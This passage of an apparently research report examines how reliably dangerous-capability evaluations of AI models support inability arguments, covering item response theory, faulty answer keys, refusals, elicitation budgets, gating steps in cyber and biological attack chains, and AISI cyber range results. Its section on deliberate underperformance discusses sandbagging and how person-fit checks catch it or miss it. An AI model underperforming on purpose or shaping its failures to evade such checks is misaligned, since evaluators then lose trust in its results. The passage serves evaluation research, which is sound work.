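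Suppose the most capable models in a sample all pass an item and the rest fail it. Making the item's curve steeper always improves the fit, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. With few models, such clean splits often occur by chance, so a tester who picks the items with the highest estimates will pick many whose estimates are high only by chance. This may be why adaptive selection did so badly on SafetyBench, with 19 models and 11,435 items to choose from, though Spagliardi and colleagues don't test that explanation.

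Regularization reduces this problem by building into the fit an assumption that extreme values are unlikely. With it, the top 25 items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. That is a big improvement, but the items still lost about a third of their discrimination on AdvBench, even with more than 80 models in each half.

This also qualifies the finding that items differ in discrimination. Tests decisively rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, but BIC, a stricter criterion that penalizes each extra parameter more heavily, preferred the Rasch model, which assumes equal discrimination, on seven of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, and they are probably right that the differences are real. The split-half check suggests that about 170 AI models are enough to show that items differ, but not to say confidently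 which items are best.

A closer fit doesn't guarantee better predictions, either. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter models on translated mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The models with more parameters fit the data more closely within each language. The researchers then refitted all three on 80% of the AI models and tested them on the rest. The Rasch model's error stayed about the same, while the two- and three-parameter models kept a large upward bias on the general-knowledge questions.

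### Models from one family

All these calculations assume that the AI models are independent test-takers, but related models are not. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular source of results for IRT, has thousands of models, but Krumdick and colleagues note that most are adaptations of a small set of base models.

The 192 models in the refusal study come from 36 developers, but seven of those developers account for 122 of the models, including 36 from Alibaba. Even the number of developers overstates the variety, since several release modified versions of another company's model. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried some of the models again, two entries with different names gave such similar answers that they were probably the same model.

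FUSE's 12 models include four from Anthropic, four from OpenAI, three from DeepSeek and one from Moonshot. If, after accounting for ability, any two models from the same developer had a correlation of 0.5 in whether they answer a question correctly, the 12 models would provide as much information about a question's difficulty as about five independent ones. The 0.5 is illustrative, and the true correlation will differ between questions.

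The effect could be especially strong on hazard questions. If one developer filtered a dangerous subject out of its training data, all its models would fail those questions, and the questions would look harder than they are for other developers' models. Jin and colleagues left out one model at a time, which won't reveal this because the developer's remaining models still fail. Leaving out a whole family of models at a time would reveal it.

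Repeated runs of the same model show how noisy each cell of the response matrix is. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked the same models the same questions again, the results changed on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another, where the scoring program was very sensitive to wording. One model gave different results on a third of the items after two months, probably because its provider had changed it. If so, a difficulty estimate that combines the old and new results would treat two different models as one.

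### How many models are enough?

Whether so few models can give a trustworthy difficulty estimate depends on the item. The next table gives the standard error of that estimate under the Rasch model, and the last column gives it for a four-choice question with a guessing floor. The table assumes that the models are independent and equally able, and that their abilities are known.

| Number of models | Half the models succeed | One in 20 succeeds | One in 20 knows the answer, four choices |
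|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 29 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 2.4 |
| 77 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| 192 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Models needed for 0.3 | 45 | about 230 | about 1,800 |

A few dozen independent models are enough to roughly estimate how hard an item of medium difficulty is. For a multiple-choice question that only one model in 20 can answer, a tester would need about 1,800, far more than the number of independently built models that exist. Adding small, weak models would hardly help, because they would almost certainly fail the question and their failures would add almost no information. The two-parameter IRT model needs even more data.

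With samples this small, a tester can rely on a ranking if it holds when each model family is left out in turn and also holds for models not used in the fit. Discrimination estimates need regularization and a split-half check before anyone uses them to choose items. For questions that almost every model fails, it is more honest to report how many models succeeded than to report a difficulty estimate (b), and to take the difficulty from human results where those exist.

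## What can a failure on a hard task mean?

An AI model that fails a hard task ten times out of ten may lack the required skill, but there are at least five other explanations. The task may be broken or its answer key wrong. The marking program may have counted refusals as errors. The testers may have allowed too few attempts, tokens or tools. The model may have deliberately done worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Or the model may have been unlucky. An inability argument is sound only if the model lacks the skill, and each of the other explanations would make the model look safer than it is.

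The table lists a check for each explanation.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the task many more times with the same setup | The model occasionally succeeds |
| Broken task or wrong key | Submit a solution that an expert has verified | The verified solution also fails |
| Refusal counted as error | Read the responses and run a helpful-only version | The helpful-only version succeeds |
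| Weak elicitation | Raise the token limit, add tools, reword the task | The success rate rises |
| Deliberate underperformance | Compare the results with the model's other results, past and present | The model fails items it should find easy, or scores far below its earlier level |
| Inability | Run all the other checks, then test the same skill in different tasks | The model keeps failing |

A model can fail a hard task for more than one reason. It might refuse in four of ten runs and run out of tokens in the other six.

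### Ten failures in ten runs

If a model has a chance p of success on each run and the runs are independent, it fails all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence, a tester sets this probability to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs this gives 25.9%. A model that would succeed about one time in four can therefore easily look incapable.

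| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

An attacker who can retry may need a success rate of only a few percent, which ten runs can't rule out.

Pooling results across tasks limits only the model's average success rate. If a model fails 20 tasks ten times each, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.5% for the 200 failures. The model could still have a 26% chance on one task and no chance on the other 19. If that one task represents the skill an attacker lacks, the average is the wrong figure to use. Testers should also expect some tasks to look impossible by chance. If the model's true success rate were 10% on all 20 tasks, it would fail all ten runs on about seven of them.

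The formula accounts only for bad luck. If a model fails a task a thousand times because the answer key is wrong, the formula still gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its success rate, but that limit is not evidence of the model's skill or lack of it.

### Broken tasks and wrong answer keys

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 coding problems from real software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Expert engineers screened the problems for faults in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

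In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one problem's tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention.

A success on problems like these can be more suspicious than a failure. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One problem required a parameter that its description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which it had presumably seen in training.

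Answer keys can be wrong even when experts write and check them. FrontierMath consists of several hundred original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems.

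Fixing an item can turn failures into successes without any change to the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two such cases from January 2026, both in the hardest tier. For one problem, the marking program was faulty, and when Epoch re-marked the old answers, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The other problem had an error in its statement. Epoch corrected the error and reran the models that had scored over 10% on the tier, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the problem.

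### Finding bad items with IRT

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a response matrix to find bad items automatically. They collected results from 114 models on 20,986 items from seven tests. Some of the tests cover mathematics and science, and others ask which of several answers to a request is best. The researchers used the four-parameter formula, which adds a ceiling, d, to the guessing floor, c:

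P = c + (d − c)L

L is again the logistic part, which rises with ability. Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each item, one with d = 1 and one with d = 0. When d = 1, a very able model always matches the answer key. When d = 0, the formula becomes P = c(1 − L), so the chance of matching the key falls towards zero as ability rises. If the d = 0 curve fits better, the strongest models are the ones that disagree with the key, and the key may be wrong.

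The method flagged 874 items. About 81% of those had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. One flagged question asks how many apples two neighbors eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer, 240, isn't among the options, and the key gives 150. When Land and Bikel set aside the items with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong key. These percentages are approximate because they rest on judgments GPT-5.4 made after reading other models' arguments for and against each key. The researchers checked the strongest cases by hand.

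Hazard tests would benefit less from this method because they include fewer models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items had a wrong answer key. That share fell to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven. FUSE, with 12 models, would fall between the last two figures.

The method can also flag a trick question whose answer key is correct. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it flagged 6 of 165. Land and Bikel treat those six keys as correct, because two other experts had to answer each question correctly before it entered the set. They suggest that weaker models guessed at random while stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong option. This looks the same as a wrong key in a response matrix, so an expert has to read the question.

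### Do errors gather among the hardest items?

The hardest items are more likely to contain errors if "hardest" means the items that models fail, but apparently not if it means the items that the people who wrote the test considered hardest. In FrontierMath, Epoch AI corrected or removed 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers (128 of 300) and 38% of those in Tier 4 (19 of 50). That difference could easily be chance, because Tier 4 has only 50 problems. Epoch did remove a much larger share of Tier 4 outright (7 of 50, against 5 of 300), perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

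In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 questions about images. All 12 models got the same 695 questions wrong, and manual checks found defects in 27.8% of these. By comparison, the researchers confirmed defects in 18% of the 8,831 questions that remained after they removed those that models could answer without the image or almost always got right.

In Land and Bikel's data, there were only 27 items on which all 108 text-writing models disagreed with the key. All 27 were faulty. The key was wrong for 22, and the other five had no single best answer. These items all asked which of several answers was better, and rule-produced keys for such items are wrong more often than keys for factual questions. BioEVAL's reviewers likewise wanted to change or drop most of the questions that were solved least often.

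As models improve, faulty tasks make up a larger share of their failures, because the models solve more of the sound tasks. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, ten of which are impossible because of a fault. A model that solves 30 of the 90 sound tasks has 70 failures, and 14% of them are due to faults. A better model that solves 80 of the sound tasks has only 20 failures, and half of them are due to faults. So the better the models get, the more important it is to check the remaining failures before using them in an inability argument.

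Dismissing every item that all models fail would be a mistake, though, because nearly three-quarters of the 695 image questions had no confirmed defect.

### Refusals counted as errors

Refusals are the easiest of these explanations to check, because evaluators can read the responses. To detect marking problems in general, Yuan and colleagues flagged a question if their program could find an answer in fewer than half of the responses. On a hazard test, the same rule would catch blank replies and outright refusals. It would miss vague or incomplete answers given for safety reasons, because the program would find an answer and mark it wrong.

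A harmless task that needs the same skill can help with those cases. If a model can work out why a routine experiment failed but does badly when the same mistake occurs in work with a dangerous organism, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Without such a task or a helpful-only version, a developer can still report right, wrong and refused answers separately, so that readers can see how much of the failure rate comes from refusals. For Astra's tacit-knowledge questions, refusals made up nearly three-quarters of the failure rate.

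### Attempts, tokens, tools and wording

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the 48 problems then in the tier, one through OpenAI's web app and one with Epoch's own software. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so it solved two in the second run that it had failed in the first. It solved four both times, including one that no other model had solved. OpenAI had access to 28 of the problems because it funded the project, but five of the eight solved problems were among the 20 that OpenAI couldn't access, so memorization probably doesn't explain the result.

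Because the two runs used different software, the extra successes could have come from the setup or from luck. AISI's cyber tests show the effect of budget more clearly. GPT-5.5 solved one of the longest tasks reliably only after AISI removed the token limit. Anyone who based a safety argument on the capped result would have concluded that the model couldn't do that task reliably.

Testers can check whether a limited budget caused the failures by raising it in steps until the success rate stops rising. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, as AISI found in its simulated networks, failures at that budget don't show where the model's limit is.

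A model's score can also depend on how the questions are worded. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, gave seven small open models eight sets of language and reasoning questions, in the original wording and in many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and question set, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over the rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. They found the same problem in GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Repeating a question in its original wording would not reveal this, because every repetition has the same bias.

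### Deliberate underperformance

A model might underperform because someone has instructed or trained it to, or because it detects that it is being tested. If it underperforms on only some items, its results may show an unusual pattern, such as failures on several easy items but passes on hard ones.

Person-fit statistics measure this kind of oddness. The tester estimates the model's ability and uses IRT to calculate how probable its exact pattern of successes and failures is at that ability. The tester then takes the logarithm of this probability, subtracts the value expected at that ability, and divides the difference by the standard deviation. A result near zero is typical, and a strongly negative one means that the pattern is unusual for a model of that ability.

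In the earlier ten-task example, Model A solved the six easiest tasks and has a person-fit value of +1.4. Model B solved the two hardest tasks but failed tasks of medium difficulty, and has a value of −1.2. With only ten tasks, a value of −1.2 is not very rare, so a tester would want more tasks before drawing a conclusion.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, where a refusal counts as a success. They told models that they were under evaluation and should therefore behave with maximum caution, which made the models look safer than they normally are. Depending on the run, the instruction applied to every request, only to the category of harm on which the model was weakest, or only to requests that contained a trigger phrase. The researchers set the cutoff so that 10% of 171 ordinary models would fall below it and count as false positives.

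| Where the model underperformed | Person-fit caught | Range across three versions of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 90% | 80–100% |
| Trigger phrase only | 97% | 90–100% |
| Every request | 35% | 18–70% |

Person-fit caught at least 80% of the selective runs under every version of the instruction. But each group had only 10 or 11 runs, and with 8 caught out of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

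False positives matter more when real cases are rare. If one model in 20 underperformed selectively and the method caught 90% of such cases, a check of 100 models would flag about 14, and only four or five would be real cases. Contamination, refusals on one subject, or an unusual mix of skills can also produce odd results. A flag is a reason to read the transcripts, but it doesn't prove that the model held back.

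Person-fit checks mostly miss uniform underperformance because the model looks like an ordinary model with lower ability. Catching it requires an earlier estimate of the same model's ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave the models a 40-item test and compared each result with the model's normal level. This comparison caught 84% of the uniform runs, and combining it with person-fit caught 94% to 97% of the runs of each kind.

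These results may not carry over to dangerous-capability evaluations. The models in the study were following an instruction, and they were refusing more than usual rather than pretending to lack a skill. The researchers point out that a model trained to evade the checks could be harder to catch. Even in principle, person-fit can't detect a model that underperforms by solving every task up to some difficulty and failing everything above it. Its results would fit a Guttman scale perfectly, so its person-fit value would be excellent. An inability argument relies on this same pattern.

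Comparing current results with past ones might catch such a model, but a newly trained model may have no reliable past results. A tester can instead compare it with its predecessor, or briefly train it on a few solved tasks of the same kind. If it can solve many others after this training, it probably had most of the skill already.

### When the model really can't do it

Besides ruling out other explanations, testers can support a claim of inability with positive evidence. If the model gets stuck at the same step in several different tasks, and finishes each task when testers supply that step, it probably can't do the step on its own. The claim is stronger if a person or another model has solved the same tasks with the same tools, since that shows the tasks aren't broken.

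Cost makes it hard to rule out both bad luck, which takes many runs, and weak elicitation, which takes large ones. With a billion tokens for one task, a tester could make 400 runs of 2.5 million tokens each. If all of them failed, the success rate at that size would be below about 0.7%, but the model might still succeed with more tokens. The tester could instead make ten runs of 100 million tokens each, the most that AISI allows in its simulated networks. If those all failed, the true success rate could still be 26%.

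## Which steps decide whether a harmful project succeeds?

Running hundreds of large attempts at every task would cost too much, so testers have to choose which failures to retest this thoroughly. The best candidates are failures at gating steps. A step is gating if the project needs it, the actor would probably fail at it without help, and no easier route avoids it.

A very hard step may not decide whether a project succeeds, because the actor may have a way around it. Finding a previously unknown software flaw is among the hardest tasks in hacking, but an attacker who can trick an employee into giving up a password may not need to find one. A model that can't find such flaws could still help that attacker.

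An easy step can decide whether a project succeeds if the actor is bad at it. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. If a model attacks a network by itself, such an error can end the attack at a step that any technician could manage. A technician supervising the model could get it past that step, so the step would no longer decide the outcome.

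The steps that decide whether a harmful project succeeds depend on who attempts it. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a state with a small extremist cell. A state already has skilled staff, so a model might help it mainly with industrial-scale production or new agents. The cell may be unable to obtain and weaponize any agent. A test built around the state's problems could miss most of the help a model would give the cell.

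### The arithmetic of a six-step chain

Suppose a project has six steps and all of them must succeed. If p₁ is the chance of success at the first step, p₂ the chance at the second once the first has succeeded, and so on, the chance of completing the project is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use this product to compare companies' safety thresholds. They note that it is exact if each step's success rate is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. Tests usually measure each step separately, so multiplying their results assumes that success at one step doesn't change the odds of success at the next.

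| Success rates | Average | Chain success |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 90%, one at 10% | 77% | 5.9% |
| All six steps at 76.7% | 77% | 20% |
| First chain, weak step raised to 50% | 83% | 30% |
| First chain, one strong step raised to 100% | 78% | 6.6% |
| First chain, all five strong steps raised to 100% | 85% | 10% |

The first two chains have the same average, but the second succeeds more than three times as often. Raising the weak step from 10% to 50% multiplies the chance of success by five, while raising a strong step from 90% to 100% multiplies it by only 1.1. Raising all five strong steps to 100% helps much less than raising the weak step to 50%, even though the average ends up higher.

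For a given average success rate per step, a model is most likely to complete the whole chain when its success rate is the same on every step. If a tester knows only that a model averages 77% over six steps, its chance of completing all six could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

### Correlated steps, retries, other routes and human help

Success at different steps is often correlated, because a team that is good at one step tends to be good at others. Suppose half of all teams succeed at each step 95% of the time and the other half 58.3%. The average success rate per step is still 76.7%, but the success rate for the whole chain across all teams is 39%, about twice what multiplying the averages gives. However strong the correlation, if only 10% of teams can do one step, at most 10% can finish the project.

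Retries can decide whether a project succeeds. An actor who succeeds at the weak step 10% of the time, and can tell when it has worked, has a 52% chance of getting through in seven independent attempts. If every failure means restarting the whole project, the actor needs about twelve full runs for the same chance of finishing. If a failure uses up materials that the actor can't replace, the actor may not get a second attempt.

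Alternative routes also raise the chance of getting past a step. If an actor can try several routes and they succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is

p = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the routes' success rates. Adding a 50% route next to the original 10% one raises the weak step to 55%, and chain success from 5.9% to 32%. Anterola and colleagues use this formula for two stages of a biological attack, acquisition and delivery, and warn that treating either as a single hard step understates the risk. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that general-purpose AI can help identify routes around controls. A model might therefore remove a gating step without being able to do it.

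Human help changes which of a model's skills matter. The next table compares two models, each assisting a novice who succeeds 90% of the time at five steps and 10% of the time at the sixth. At each step, the novice relies on their own ability or the model's, whichever is better.

| | Five ordinary steps | Weak step | Average | Chain success alone | With the novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 10% | 77% | 5.9% | |
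| Model E | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.6% | 30% |
| Model F | 95% | 10% | 81% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

Model F is better on average and at completing the project alone, but it barely helps the novice. Model E, which almost always fails alone, makes the novice five times as likely to succeed. A developer who tested only whether the models could complete the whole project would rate Model E as safer.

The number of steps affects who is likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled biological attackers as many weak actors and a few powerful ones. They found that a powerful actor would probably be behind any attack that occurred, but that weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of necessary steps falls. Suppose there are 100 weak actors for every powerful one, and that weak actors succeed at each step 50% of the time and powerful actors 95%. If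 all of them try once, the powerful actors account for about six times as many successes as the weak ones on a ten-step project. On a five-step project, the weak actors account for about four times as many as the powerful ones. An AI model that makes a few steps trivial could make people who previously had little chance of success the source of much of the risk.

### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

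In March 2025, Google DeepMind published *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), an attempt to find the steps that hold cyberattackers back. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 observed attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, and on records of past attacks to choose seven representative types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws. They favored types that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and divided each into the same seven phases.

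To find out which phases of a cyberattack are costly, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010, such as Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert estimated the days of work and the money needed to repeat every phase of two attacks, assuming that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers then converted the days into dollars and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

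| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These figures are a reasonable guide to where AI could save a competent attacker the most work. If AI made weaponization free, an average attack in the sample would cost about a third less, so the same group could afford more attacks. But savings in one phase can't make up for failure in another, because the phases' chances of success multiply. A novice who can't install malicious software will fail at that phase, the cheapest in the table, however much the model saves on the others.

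The costs also describe repeating a particular attack as it originally happened, so they don't show whether an attacker could have avoided the expensive phase. And the 10% cutoff is low. If an attack's cost were spread evenly over the seven phases, each would account for about 14% and all seven would count as bottlenecks.

Rodriguez and colleagues used the analysis to choose 50 private hacking tasks, each aimed at one or more bottleneck skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, solved 11 of them. Its success rates ranged from 6% on exploitation to 40% on avoiding detection.

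Other research points to different bottlenecks. Anterola and colleagues cite expert estimates that AI helps ransomware attackers most with getting into a network and running code there. They also cite a test on a 32-step simulated network, where models had the most trouble moving between machines and getting data out. These findings can all be correct, since they concern which steps take a specialist the most resources, where AI would help most, and where AI gets stuck. None directly measures where a particular attacker would fail without AI.

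The disagreement affects the final estimate. Anterola and colleagues applied the ransomware success rates to a different kind of attack, a takeover of a whole network. When they varied the success rate for moving between machines from 50% to 80%, and the rate for getting data out from 70% to 95%, the estimated chance of completing every step ranged from about 5% to about 12%.

### Irregular's sets of minimum capabilities

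A single chain is too simple when an attacker can reach the same goal in different ways. Irregular therefore describes a threat as several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum requirements. An AI system poses the threat if it meets all the requirements in any one combination. The company's example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks by itself. A model that can only write targeted phishing messages is irrelevant to that threat, but the risk is much higher if it also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines.

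An inability argument then has to show that the model misses at least one requirement in every combination. Suppose there are three:

- phishing, and moving between machines
- exploiting a known flaw, and moving between machines
- finding a new flaw, writing an exploit for it, and moving between machines

Failing at phishing blocks only the first combination. Moving between machines is part of all three, so a reliable failure at that step would block them all. If an attacker could instead buy access to the target machine directly, that would be a fourth combination that doesn't require moving between machines, and the developer would need to show another failure that blocks it to complete the argument.

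The argument therefore depends on the quality of the list of combinations. Ackerman and colleagues know of no benchmark developer who has planned or carried out a biological attack, and they warn that attackers may be more motivated than test writers to find unexpected routes.

The success rate at which testers count a requirement as met also matters. With a cutoff of 10%, a model could just meet all four requirements in a combination and still complete the whole attack only once in 10,000 independent attempts. With a cutoff of 80%, such a model would succeed 41% of the time. The cutoff should depend on the number of steps and on how many of them the attacker can retry.

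### A comparable analysis for biology

Anterola and colleagues come closest to doing Google's analysis for biology. They divide an attack into six stages, name the main barrier at each, and list the tests relevant to it.

| Stage | Main barrier | Tests in their list |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Information | Long-form planning questions, ProtocolQA |
| Acquisition | Physical access and screening | ProtocolQA, OpenAI's tests of agents with biology tools |
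| Enhancement | Tacit knowledge | SecureBio's virology test, ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, a sequence-modeling test |
| Formulation | Tacit knowledge | TroubleshootingBench |
| Delivery | Physical and operational | None specific to this stage |
| Evasion | Institutional | None |

Anthropic's uplift trials with experts cover the first five stages, but outside researchers can't replicate them. The other tests mostly cover ideation and enhancement. Anterola and colleagues consider acquisition, formulation and delivery the stages that currently hold attackers back. If they are right, large gains at the other stages would only slightly raise the chance that the whole project succeeds.

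Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this reassurance rests partly on an assumed structure rather than on measurements, and they give no success rates for the six stages. Google's experts could estimate the cost of 13 real attacks, but there have been practically no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Specialists can estimate how often a hypothetical novice would fail at each stage, but nobody can check those estimates against real attempts. Anterola and colleagues also expect the barriers to weaken as laboratory automation and AI design tools turn some physical problems into informational ones.

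Biologists also disagree about how much the physical steps matter. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found that tests mostly left out two obstacles that skeptics emphasize, hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment. But Ho and Berg doubt that hands-on skill is a much bigger obstacle than the others, since expert virologists don't seem to single it out. They also note the counterargument that many people already have access to the equipment, or that an attacker may not need it. The skeptics believe the physical work is a gating step because novices would fail at it and couldn't avoid it, and their opponents question both claims.

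Researchers also divide the chain differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also has six stages, but it includes one for amplifying an attack's effects and none for evasion. Such choices can hide a gating step. If a tester splits a step with a 10% success rate into two steps at 32% each, the chain's overall success rate stays about the same, but neither new step looks nearly as weak. Testers should therefore divide the chain before they see any results, and check whether their conclusions hold under a different division.

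### Testing whether failures cluster at one step

If testers label each item with its step, they can check whether a model's failures cluster at a gating step. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recommend designing tasks that correspond to steps on a pathway to harm. The three tasks in *ABC-Bench*, their test of AI agents in biology, do so but don't cover the whole pathway.

To allow for some steps having harder items, the tester compares the results with the chance of success, P, that IRT predicts for each item. For the items at one step, the tester computes

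z = (items solved − sum of P) / √(sum of P × (1 − P))

which is the gap between the actual and expected number of successes, in standard deviations. For 20 items with an expected rate of 60%, the model should solve 12, with a standard deviation of 2.19. If it solves only 5, z is (5 − 12)/2.19, or about −3.2. A result that low would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

| | Items | Expected | Solved | z |
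|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 20 | 16 | 17 | +0.6 |
| Step 2 | 20 | 12 | 5 | −3.2 |
| Step 3 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The model's success rate is lowest at Step 3, but it did exactly as well there as its overall ability predicts. Its only specific weakness is at Step 2. Success rates matter more than z for assessing risk, because a model that solves 20% of the items at Step 3 isn't much help there, whatever its z. Testers can use z to see when a model's overall ability is a misleading guide to one step, and so where to look for a cause.

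The cause may be refusals, which tend to cluster at the most hazardous steps. In tests by Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, three models refused every attempt at one task, and two of them never refused another. If testers had marked the refusals as failures, z would have been strongly negative for the first task even if the models had the skill.

Several other problems can make z look more decisive than it is:

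- The model's ability is itself an estimate. With a standard error of 0.3, the −3.2 shrinks to about −2.7. Testers should also estimate the ability from items at the other steps, since otherwise the failures they are investigating lower the expected rate.
- Items may be variants of each other. If the 20 items are really five problems in four versions, and the versions always succeed or fail together, z is only −1.6.
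- Testers usually check every step. With six steps, there is about a 13% chance that at least one z will fall below −2 by luck alone.

With too few items at a step, a tester can miss a real weakness there. A tester needs about 50 items at that step to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 40%.

Successes can also cluster. Ackerman and colleagues describe a model that fails 75% of the questions on tacit knowledge but correctly answers the 25% that together explain how to complete one weapons-related task. Its low score would understate the risk. If the questions were labeled by task, z would be strongly positive for that task.

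### Who labels the items?

Labels can come from the people who write the items, from outside experts or from a language model. Ackerman and colleagues divide a bacterial attack into broad categories, then elements, then specific tasks, and write questions that an attacker might ask to complete each task. Every prompt therefore has a label before any model attempts it. The tasks include work that isn't biological, such as choosing a target or avoiding detection, which a set of science questions would leave out.

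Labelling an existing test is harder because one item can involve several steps. Anterola and colleagues assign ProtocolQA to three of their six stages, so if a model fails a ProtocolQA question, the label doesn't show which stage caused the failure. Jin and colleagues classified FUSE's questions with a language model's help, but they only had to separate general from hazardous knowledge, which is probably easier than choosing among six stages.

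Two labellers should work independently and compare their results, but the percentage of items on which they agree can mislead. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers agree on 75% of items. If each spreads the items evenly over six steps, they would agree on 17% by chance, and κ is 0.70. If both put 80% of the items in the same step and spread the rest evenly, they would agree on 65% by chance, and κ is only 0.29. Biology tests could easily resemble the second case, because many of their items concern the same few steps.

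Labelling test items with the wrong step makes a model's success rates on different steps look more alike than they are. If a model's true success rate is 10% at the gating step and 60% elsewhere, and a quarter of the items labelled as gating belong elsewhere, the measured gating rate is 22.5%, and the estimated chance of completing the whole chain more than doubles. If the model is better at the gating step than elsewhere, the same errors lower the estimate and understate the danger.

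There is little published evidence on how much labellers agree. Rodriguez and colleagues report no measure of agreement on which skill each of their 50 tasks tests. Two experts independently estimated the costs of the phases for seven of the 13 attacks, and one expert did so for each of the other six. The experts then saw each other's estimates or received comments, and could revise their own. This probably improved the final figures, but agreement after such an exchange is weaker evidence than agreement beforehand. Also publishing the first estimates would show how much the experts initially disagreed about which phases were bottlenecks.

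## At which steps do models fail in cyber and biological tests?

The evidence on where AI models fail is more detailed for cyber tests than for biological ones, because a program can record how far a model gets through a simulated attack. Much of this evidence comes from AISI's narrow cyber tasks and its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must chain many steps into a complete attack.

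### Expert tasks and complete attacks

Before April 2025, no model could solve any of AISI's expert-level tasks. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview means little, because Mythos Preview's own score differs by about 4 points between the two reports.

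AISI also tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a company's whole network. The network has four sections and about 20 machines, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten runs, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. AISI reported in its update on cyber progress that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished six of ten runs. With only ten runs each, two equally good versions could differ by three or more finished runs about a quarter of the time.

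Most of the 32 steps must be much easier than an expert task. If Mythos Preview had succeeded at each step 73% of the time, independently, it would have finished about one run in 24,000. Finishing three runs in ten requires a success rate of about 96% per step.

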